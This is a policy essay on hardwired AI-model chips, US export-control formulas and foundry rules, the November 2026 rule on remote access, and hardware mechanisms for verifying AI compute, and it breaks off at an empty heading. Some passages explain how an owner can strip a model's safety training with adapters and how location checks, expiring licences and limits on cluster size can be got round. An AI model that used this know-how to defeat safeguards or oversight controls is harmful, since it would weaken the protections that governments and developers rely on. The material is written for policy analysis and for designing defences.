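Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by current standards. heise online notes that a compressed version runs on a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer, though very slowly. Taalas's second-generation chip, the HC2, should hold about 20 billion weights and use a standard 4-bit format. The company planned to deploy it with a leading model in the winter of 2026–27.

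At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights needs 50 chips, each holding a different part of the model. Hardwiring a large model would make little sense if every chip needed its own full set of masks. Assuming one mask per layer, 50 separate designs of 100 layers would take 5,000 masks. If the chips share 98 layers and differ in only two, the total is 198.

ServeTheHome also points out that a fault in one design holds up all the others. If each of the 50 designs has a 98% chance of coming back from the factory without a serious mistake, the chance that all 50 do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

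Many large models also use only a small fraction of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and would need 15 HC2 chips, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. A hardwired chip holds the idle weights in processor silicon, which costs more than the memory that holds them on a GPU, so these models benefit less from hardwiring.

The finished system could still be small. Ten HC1 cards fit in one air-cooled server that draws 2.5 kilowatts. If HC2 cards are similar, a trillion-weight model would need five servers, drawing 12.5 kilowatts in total. Nobody has shown that a model spread over dozens of these chips keeps the HC1's speed, and aicentral calls this a much harder engineering problem than the one Taalas has solved.

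### AMD's purchase and other hardwired designs

AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would build systems combining Taalas's technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

AMD hasn't said exactly what it will sell, and it might drop the chips but keep the engineers. xpu.pub suggests that GPUs could process the prompt and hardwired chips could generate the reply. It also suggests putting some FPGA circuitry beside the fixed weights, so that an owner could add functions the original chip lacked. AMD has the parts for this because it owns Xilinx, which makes FPGAs.

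Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck* mentions reports of an internal Google chip called Frozen v2 that hardwires parts of the architecture of Google's Gemini models. If the chip fixes the architecture but not the weights, it could run later versions of Gemini that keep the same architecture, and it would count as a programmable accelerator.

Researchers have been interested in hardwired neural networks since the 1980s. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that encodes weights in the paths of its metal wires. It reports mask costs 112 times lower and energy efficiency 1,047 times that of Nvidia's H100 GPU. The energy figure is far higher than any Taalas claims for an existing chip, and *Physical Foundation Models* treats it as a prediction. That paper goes further, proposing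 materials that would do the whole calculation as light or current passes through them.

### What hardwiring does to copying

Someone who steals an HC1 can use it only to run Llama 3.1 8B, and can't train a model on it. The chip can still help with training indirectly, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. An HC1 running continuously at 17,000 tokens per second would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Few people want that much text from a weak model from 2024, but a chip with a leading model built into the circuit would be a fast source of training data for somebody else's model.

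Every copy has to come from a factory, so the maker can stop a model from spreading further by ending production, which the publisher of a weights file can't do. This makes no difference for the HC1, because Meta has already published the weights of Llama 3.1. It would matter if a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its best models secret, sold those models as chips.

Such a company would have to consider that a buyer could, in principle, extract the weights from the chip. The weights are stored as a physical pattern, which a laboratory could look for by taking the chip apart and photographing its layers. The laboratory would then have to work out how the pattern represents numbers and how the parts of the model fit together. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting weights from its own design would cost 25 times as much as taking them from software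 storage. That estimate is for a different chip, so it is only a rough guide to the HC1.

Even if the factor is right, a valuable model may not be safe. Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, so a government or a large company could afford an expensive extraction. One success would be enough, because it would produce a file that anyone can copy. The file would contain the coarse weights from the chip rather than the originals, so the copy would be no better than the chip. For a company that wants to keep its model secret, selling hardwired chips is therefore safer than publishing the weights but riskier than keeping the model in its own data centre.

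Hardwired chips also need fewer scarce parts. The HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. A country or company that can't get the latest memory could still make such a chip if it had a suitable foundry, and 6-nanometre production is more common than 3-nanometre. But each new model requires another foundry order, so the maker depends on the foundry more often than a GPU owner does.

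### Running out of sight

An HC1 card plugs into an ordinary server and can run its model where no cloud provider can observe it, as Hwang predicted for specialised chips. Five servers drawing 12.5 kilowatts would be far harder to find than the 100-megawatt data centres that Sastry and colleagues consider.

A few GPUs running a downloaded model are already very hard to find, so hardwired chips differ only in degree. They would make private use cheaper and faster if the maker sold them. So far Taalas has offered the HC1 as an online service, so it can see requests and cut off customers. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* predicts that the buyers will mostly be large AI labs and companies that run models for others.

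Hardwiring also makes inspection easier. An inspector who finds a hardwired chip knows which base model it runs, and experts can test that model in advance, whereas finding a GPU reveals little about its use. The inspector would still have to check the adapter.

### Can anyone correct or recall a hardwired model?

Suppose that a year after the chips go on sale, users discover that a certain phrase makes the model give instructions for building a weapon. The maker can't replace the model for everyone the way an online provider would. It can offer a filter that checks questions and answers, or an adapter that teaches the model to refuse. Both can work fairly well, but the owner has to install them, and an owner who wants the instructions won't do so.

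An adapter is also a limited repair. Its small matrices are usually enough to change the model's style or make it refuse more often, but they are unlikely to give a weak model much better judgement. The original weights remain unchanged, so the fault returns if someone removes the adapter.

A thorough repair requires new chips. Retraining normally changes nearly every weight, so a trillion-weight model would need 50 new chip designs. The maker might need only one if engineers could confine the retraining to the layers on a single chip. Either way, it would have to persuade owners to return or discard the old hardware. A maker that keeps all the chips in its own data centres avoids these problems because it can turn the chips off.

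Owners can also use the adapter memory to undo safety training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. People already do this with open-weight models on GPUs. Hardwiring gives no obvious protection against it, since the chip adds BA to W whatever B and A contain. An adapter made for the normal version of Llama might work less well on the HC1's coarser weights, but someone could train one for the coarse version.

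The maker could have the chip reject any adapter without a valid signature, as many FPGAs do with bitstreams, or leave out the adapter memory. Either design would keep its safety training better than any downloaded model can, because the chip's owner couldn't edit the weights. People could still look for prompts that get around the refusals, and leaving out the adapter memory would take away the maker's best tool for fixing those weaknesses. A signature requirement would let the maker block other people's adapters and still issue its own fixes, provided that its key stays secret and owners install the updates.

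### Does a model stay useful for long enough?

All of this matters only if people buy hardwired chips, and that depends on how quickly models go out of date. xpu.pub thinks the risk of obsolescence outweighs the gains except in products that rarely need updates. (The HC1 itself, at 200 watts, is far too power-hungry for most such products, and heise online notes that Taalas is aiming at data centres.)

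The break-even point for hardwired chips depends on how long their model stays in use, rather than on the number of chips, as in the formula for ASICs. Suppose GPUs last five years and cost k times as much as hardwired chips that do the same work. Ignoring electricity, the hardwired chips are cheaper if their model stays in use for more than 60/k months. Taalas claims that its system costs 20 times less to build, which would put the break-even point at three months. If the true ratio is closer to three, as the costs per token suggest, the break-even point is about 20 months.

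Twenty months is a long time for a leading model. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and V4-Flash seven months later. But businesses don't replace a model every time a better one comes out. aicentral argues that companies keep a model for months or years once they have tested it and built products around it, and The Next Platform notes that users complained when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of products, says that making hardwired chips for a model in reasonable numbers costs a hundredth as much as training it. By his estimate, the chips are a small extra expense for a lab that already expects to serve one model to millions of people.

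I expect the first real market for these chips to be cheap, routine jobs such as sorting messages or pulling data out of documents, where an old model is good enough and the texts are short.

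## How export law treats the different kinds of chip

US export law measures GPUs, FPGAs, programmable accelerators and hardwired-model chips with the same formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, sorts AI chips mainly by how much arithmetic they can do per second. It also applies older limits to FPGAs and a special rule to foundries, and for some chips these matter more than the formula.

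The bureau's authority extends to chips that never enter the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software, and the United States claims legal control over the chips these factories make. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai.

### The 3A090 formula

AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, in the US list of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in October 2022. A year later, it reset the entry's limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) after learning that some chips below the old limits could train AI models almost as well as chips above them.

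The entry relies on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. It is multiplied by 2 because each step counts as two operations on data sheets. b is the length in bits of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying by b gives about the same result for both. If the results differ, the exporter has to use the highest. Some GPUs can double their advertised speed by skipping zeros, but the formula uses the speed without skipping.

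The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors). It is meant to stop designers from getting around the TPP limit with smaller chips. If a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 750 square millimetres were split into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 2,000, but its performance density would still be 8.

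A chip belongs in the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The milder class, 3A090.b, covers two overlapping groups of slower chips. One has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and the other has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters can sometimes ship 3A090.b chips by notifying the bureau instead of getting a full licence.

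Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are covered by 3A090 only if their maker designed or marketed them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card made for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a density of nearly 8. A data-centre card with those figures would be in the stricter class, but the gaming card is not covered. The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is covered despite being a gaming card too.

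This test depends on the maker's intentions, but an owner can still put a few hundred gaming cards in a warehouse and run AI models on them. The cards have less memory and slower connections than data-centre GPUs, which makes them a poor choice for training a large model, but nothing in the chip prevents it.

### TPP for each kind of chip

| Chip | Kind | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
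|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | GPU | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H200 | GPU | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Google's first TPU | Programmable accelerator | 91.8 | 8 | 734 |
| Google's Ironwood TPU (2025) | Programmable accelerator | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 |
| AMD V80 | FPGA | about 65 | 8 | about 520 |
| Taalas HC1 | Hardwired-model chip | about 272 | 8 or 16 | about 2,180 or 4,350 |

The calculation is simple for GPUs and programmable accelerators. Each of the first TPU's 65,536 arithmetic units did one step per clock cycle at 700 megahertz. That makes 45.9 trillion steps per second, or 91.8 trillion operations at two operations per step, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 734. Ironwood's TPP is 50 times as high, and more than twice that of the H200. A TPU can't run general software such as a word processor, but this doesn't affect its TPP.

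The notes to 3A090 list FPGAs by name, next to GPUs, TPUs and ASICs, so the bureau clearly meant to include them. But their TPP is harder to calculate because M depends partly on the circuit that the owner loads. The V80 has about 10,800 DSP blocks. If each did three 8-bit steps per tick at one gigahertz, the chip's TPP would be about 520. The language-model design that He and colleagues built for it peaks at 5.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 85. An owner could also build extra multipliers from lookup tables and perhaps add a few hundred points. The formula uses the theoretical maximum, so the highest figure should count, but all of these are well below 1,600.

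The table's figures for the HC1 are estimates based on its published speed. The chip uses each of its 8 billion weights about once per token, so it does about 136 trillion steps, or 272 trillion operations, per second at 17,000 tokens per second. Its weights are only 3 or 6 bits long, but b depends on the longer number in each multiplication, which is probably the data passing through the model. If the data is 8 bits long, the HC1 has a TPP of about 2,180 and a density of 2.7, just outside both classes. With 16-bit data, the figures are about 4,350 and 5.3, and the chip falls into 3A090.b. Its theoretical maximum could also be higher than the estimate based on published speed.

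A chip with fixed weights can get the same result as multiplication by shifting and adding, so its maker might argue that it doesn't multiply. The bureau would probably reject this argument, because the definition describes the calculation (D = A × B + C) and doesn't require a general-purpose multiplier.

### The older limits on FPGAs

FPGAs were on the control list long before 3A090 existed. Their entry, 3A001.a.7, covers any FPGA with more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or with serial links whose combined one-way capacity is at least 500 gigabits per second. Singapore uses the same limits, which come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses.

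These limits apply to how quickly data can enter and leave the chip. That speed matters for radar and radio equipment, which has to process signals as they arrive, but it is a poor indicator of how fast the chip can run a neural network. The V80's card has four 200-gigabit-per-second network ports, so its FPGA exceeds the limit for serial links, although the FPGA's TPP is only about a third of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

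A seller needs a licence to send certain FPGAs to China. The buyer can then load a bitstream written in China without US permission, unless US law bans the use itself, as it does for missile programmes. Exporters classify an FPGA as a blank chip, so its classification stays the same whether the buyer turns it into a network switch or a radar processor.

### Where a licence requirement applies

For GPUs and FPGAs, export law mainly controls the sale of the finished chip or of a server that contains it. Nvidia knows its chip's specifications and its direct customer, so it can work out whether it needs a licence. If the customer resells the chip to someone in another country, that sale may need a licence too.

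A Chinese company can design a custom ASIC in Shanghai and have a foundry in Taiwan make it. The company needs no American licence to send the foundry the layout if the design contains no American technology. The licence requirement applies when the foundry ships the finished chips back, so the foundry has to know what it has made. The same is true of hardwired-model chips, which the foundry has to assess again for each new base model.

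US law also controls American design files. Sending China a circuit description or layout for a 3A090 chip counts as exporting the technology to develop or produce it, which requires a licence. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, another entry on the control list covers finished masks "and designs therefor", except masks for chips that aren't controlled. A further entry covers software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron-microscope images, which someone copying a finished chip would need to do.

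### Published designs

US export rules exclude published technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can get without restrictions on passing it on, for example by downloading it from a public website. The exclusion covers NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, but not a foundry's process design kit, because the kit is confidential.

The exclusion covers files but not the chips made from them. If a company enlarged NVDLA until it had a TPP of 5,000 and had TSMC make it, the chip would fall under 3A090.a. But a person in China could use the published file to run a small version on an FPGA without anyone needing a US licence, because the design is free, small FPGAs are usually below the limits in 3A001.a.7, and the owner can build the bitstream at home. Open circuit designs therefore weaken export controls most for FPGAs.

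### The 2025 restrictions on design software

Since 2022 the bureau has required licences for design software made for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. Companies could still export most other chip-design software to ordinary customers in China.

In late May 2025 the bureau told the three main sellers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, by letter that they needed a licence to export it to China. The requirement covered software for designing any chip, including those in washing machines. The bureau withdrew it in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to speed up its exports of rare earths.

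Six weeks was too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Installed copies of the design software could keep working for a while, but the software usually needs a licence key that the customer has to renew. A seller can therefore cut off a design tool after delivering it, which a foundry can't do with a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) had already clarified how the bureau's controls apply to licence keys.

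### The control on model weights

The US government also tried to control model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule also added an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as Llama 3 70B took.

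The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list now has no entry for model weights, whether published or secret. The bureau can still require a licence by letter in a particular case, as it did with design software.

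### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip company linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to receive US-controlled goods.

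*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by the US think tank CSIS, presents the case as an example of how Chinese companies could use a foundry to get around the controls. Foundries had little guidance, though since 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had told them to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance. The bureau later concluded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 limits, as it explains in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

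The same document describes two other problems. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. And a foundry often can't determine a chip's performance from the design file, either because its contract forbids it to analyse the file or the file doesn't make the performance clear. The bureau therefore chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as criteria that are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can get the number of transistors in the finished product from the company that packages it.

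### The foundry rule, step by step

The rule applies to any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Without the presumption about data centres, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 would be outside 3A090 if the customer called it a gaming chip.

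Under the 2025 version of the rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is approved or authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and attests to the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count covers all the logic in the package, so a package with two dies of 20 billion transistors counts as 40 billion. The foundry calculates a die's count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has a count of 30 billion.

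Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cerebras, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. The government considers a company's record on export controls, its ownership, and its ability to prevent misuse of its chips. An approved designer's chips can still fall under 3A090, but the foundry can rely on the designer's report of their performance.

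Authorised designers have not been through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in the bureau's groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. They can't be located in China or have a Chinese parent company. They must also fill in a form for the foundry, which sends the bureau a quarterly report with the customer's details and the number of chips sold. The form covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much.

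This status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026 a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. The bureau expected the extra time to let about 20 more designers gain approval.

The rule can cover chips that the formula would not. Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors and is made on a 6-nanometre process, so a foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, even though its TPP may be below every limit and it can run only one weak model. Taalas could easily avoid this presumption because it was based in Toronto and could be an authorised designer, and its new owner, AMD, is an approved one. A start-up in a country outside the trusted groups could need a licence for an identical chip.

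Many FPGAs come from 28-nanometre factories, whose transistors are normally planar, so the presumption doesn't apply to them, however their owners configure them.

### What changed for foundries in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It changed the foundry rule, although most of the attention went to its limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

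Designers can no longer use a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company to overcome the presumption if they, or the headquarters of their ultimate parent, are in certain countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists these as the countries in the bureau's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised.

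The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces, each with too few transistors to be noticed. There is reportedly also concern in South Korea, where Samsung runs a foundry and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are based.

The narrower rule should be harder to evade, but it no longer distinguishes dangerous chips from others. Suppose a small Malaysian company designs a 12-nanometre camera chip with 2 billion transistors. Before November, the foundry could count the transistors and ship the chip. Now either the company needs US approval or the foundry needs a licence. A company headquartered in China can't become approved or authorised, so a foundry apparently needs a licence to ship it any logic chip from an advanced process, even one for a cheap phone.

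### Which buyers need a licence now

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for finished AI chips with the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sales.

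A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. The requirement dates from November 2023.

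Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to send 3A090.a chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, qualify for case-by-case review. Nvidia's B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

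The exporter has to meet many conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a special version for China and export it this way. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to US users, and the exports can't delay American customers' orders. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must name remote users in China and several other countries. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States also raised its tariffs on chips in the same performance range when the rule came out.

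The law firm Pillsbury describes the policy as carrying out President Trump's December 2025 announcement that the US government would get 25% of the sales. The route is open only to exports from the United States, so the seller has to bring the chips there from Taiwan first. The laboratory can then test them, and the government can collect its share.

Oddly, the bureau may consider a Chinese company's order of H200s for its data centre in Shanghai, but will presumably refuse the same order for a subsidiary in Singapore. The government can at least attach conditions to chips that go openly to China, whereas it has repeatedly caught intermediaries abroad hiding where chips end up.

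### Should the law look at speed or at what a chip can do?

The case for one formula is mainly practical. Officials don't need to decide whether a new chip counts as a GPU, and a company can't escape the rule by inventing a new architecture. If 3A090 had covered only GPUs, it would have missed Google's Ironwood and OpenAI's Jalapeño, though both can run leading models. A laboratory can also check the number the formula produces. The formula suits training well because training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on any kind of chip.

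It works less well for running models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which put it just outside both classes. But it reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, nearly as fast as the H200, and generating text depends heavily on memory speed. The bureau had to require a licence for the H20 by letter in April 2025. The memory limit in the H200 rule is a sensible response, but it only affects which licences the bureau will consider and doesn't bring any new chips into 3A090.

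TPP only partly captures what an owner can make a chip do. The formula uses a theoretical maximum, so an exporter can't lower a GPU's TPP by shipping it with slow software. But it doesn't account for uses that need little arithmetic. An FPGA with a TPP of 500 might be excellent for radar, and only the older limits on its connections would cover it.

Export law could refer to programmability directly, as it already does for chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones. The entry for these chips used to cover those that "perform" certain functions, and a correction printed in the Federal Register (2020) added those that "are programmable to perform" them. This wording works for converters because the entry also sets numerical limits on their speed and precision. A rule for AI chips would need a numerical limit too, because any processor can run a neural network slowly and the rule would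 otherwise cover every laptop. With that limit, the rule would be much like one based on TPP.

The formula works worst for hardwired-model chips, because the danger depends on which model is in the chip. A future chip with 20 billion weights, 8-bit data and the same area as the HC1 would stay outside both classes of 3A090 as long as its hardware couldn't exceed about 7,500 tokens per second. That is still over 20 times the speed of Nvidia's B200 when it serves one user with a much smaller model. Fifty such chips could hold a secret model with a trillion weights. The buyer couldn't train anything on them, but could use the model and try to extract its weights. Since November 2026, no entry in the control list has covered those weights either, so the bureau could stop the sale only by letter, and only if it knew about the sale in advance.

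## Controlling what a programmable chip is used for after it is sold

Export law can limit who buys a GPU, but it has much less control over how the buyer uses it. The same GPU can train a model to design weapons or run a shop's chatbot, and a buyer who has the chip can do either. After the sale, the company that hosts the chip or the chip itself has to enforce any limits on its use.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

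Many users of AI chips rent time on GPUs in someone else's data centre and control them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces the US position on renting to January 2009, when the Commerce Department concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. The department confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's H100 GPUs could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

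The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. Its new section, 15 CFR 744.24, applies to suppliers of 3A090 chips, or servers containing them, to foreign data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in country group D:5, which covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, and expects suppliers to identify their customers' direct and indirect owners.

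Computing power becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP (the control list's measure of speed) of all the chips involved.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 36,912 | about 325 |

A company with 760 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could repeat the training of Llama 3 70B in about eight months, but it would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model on one rented cluster. It restricts running models much less, since the same 760 GPUs could hold more than 90 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at eight GPUs per copy.

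The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose ten sites each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers. If the sites are linked, they count as 5,000 GPUs and need a licence. If they aren't, each one apparently stays under the limit. Training one model across all ten sites requires the links, but running a separate copy at each site doesn't.

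A GPU's use can change after it is sold, so the rule also covers changes of use. A data centre in Norway might buy 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The data centre's owner or operator would then need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot switch off the chips they already have, so it threatens their supply of new ones. The threat seems serious. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their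 Nvidia chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network or products for an online shop. But a company could rent 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. Adding up the GPUs' TPP doesn't reveal this, so the exemption works only if the operator knows roughly what its customers are running.

Another gap, which Nanos and colleagues point out, is that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would at least let the providers know who was renting.

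The rule also applies only to hardware covered by 3A090, so it doesn't restrict a data centre full of FPGAs or hardwired-model chips that fall outside that entry, whatever model they run.

### Putting limits into the chip

A government that relies on hosts has to trust them, and some hosts are the companies it most wants to watch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for the hardware to do some of this monitoring. Some of them require new silicon, but others need only new firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip and that the chip's maker can update.

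#### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip answered, and uses the delay to calculate the farthest the chip could be from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between a server and a chip. If a server in Singapore queries a chip over fibre and receives its response after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, because a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

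An owner can easily delay an answer, but this doesn't help much, because the authorities can treat a chip that always answers slowly as if it were in a forbidden country. Speeding up an answer is the more useful trick. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a system that estimates distance from typical delays will place a chip too close if its owner has rented a direct fibre line. Using the physical limit instead avoids this mistake but gives a vaguer location. (The limit should really be 150 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, since radio signals are faster than light in fibre. That still rules out Shanghai.)

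The location check doesn't stop a chip from working. Someone has to act on the result, for example by inspecting the data centre or refusing to sell its owner more chips. A chip that already has a well-protected secret key may need only new firmware to support the check. If the owner copies the key, a different chip in a permitted country can respond in place of the original.

#### Licences that expire

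An offline licence is a file that lets a chip do a certain amount of work. The chip has a meter, which might count clock cycles, operations or data moved to and from memory. When the count reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, so the method also works in data centres kept offline for security.

On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, a licence for 3.9 quadrillion cycles would last about 30 days of continuous use. The authority signs the licence so that nobody can forge one, includes the chip's identity number so that it works on only one chip, and gives it a serial number so that the owner can't load it again.

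Because the chip itself enforces the limit, this is much stronger than a location check, but it requires more of the hardware. The chip must store its identity, the authority's public key and the latest serial number in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. Modern GPUs already measure many of the relevant quantities, so firmware could provide a basic version on some of these chips. A version meant to withstand a determined owner would probably need new chips.

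Companies already sell something similar. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

#### Limits on cluster size

Training a leading model requires many chips that exchange data quickly, so limiting the connections between chips would restrict training more than most other uses. One version of this limit assembles chips into a fixed group with fast links inside it and slow links to the outside. The other caps the number of chips each chip can communicate with, and an authority can raise or lower the cap.

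To enforce the limit, the chips could encrypt everything they send, and only approved partners would receive the keys. Nvidia's H100 has circuits that encrypt its connection to the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues explain that the faster links between GPUs would need such circuits too. Firmware could therefore enforce the limit reliably only on chips that have the right circuits. Fixed groups also make maintenance harder, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and someone has to be able to replace them.

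The main way around the limit is to divide the training between groups. Each group works on part of the data, and they share only the resulting changes to the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, these changes total 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and take almost two minutes to cross a 10-gigabit connection. If the groups shared them after every ten-second training step, training would take about twelve times as long. But some newer methods share them only every few hundred steps. Sharing every 500 steps adds about 2% to the training time.

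An owner could get around limits on cluster size by breaking the protection on a few devices and using them to connect groups of chips, whereas getting around licences means breaking the protection on every chip. If training across distant clusters keeps improving, limits on cluster size will probably be the first of these mechanisms to fail.

#### Checking the workload

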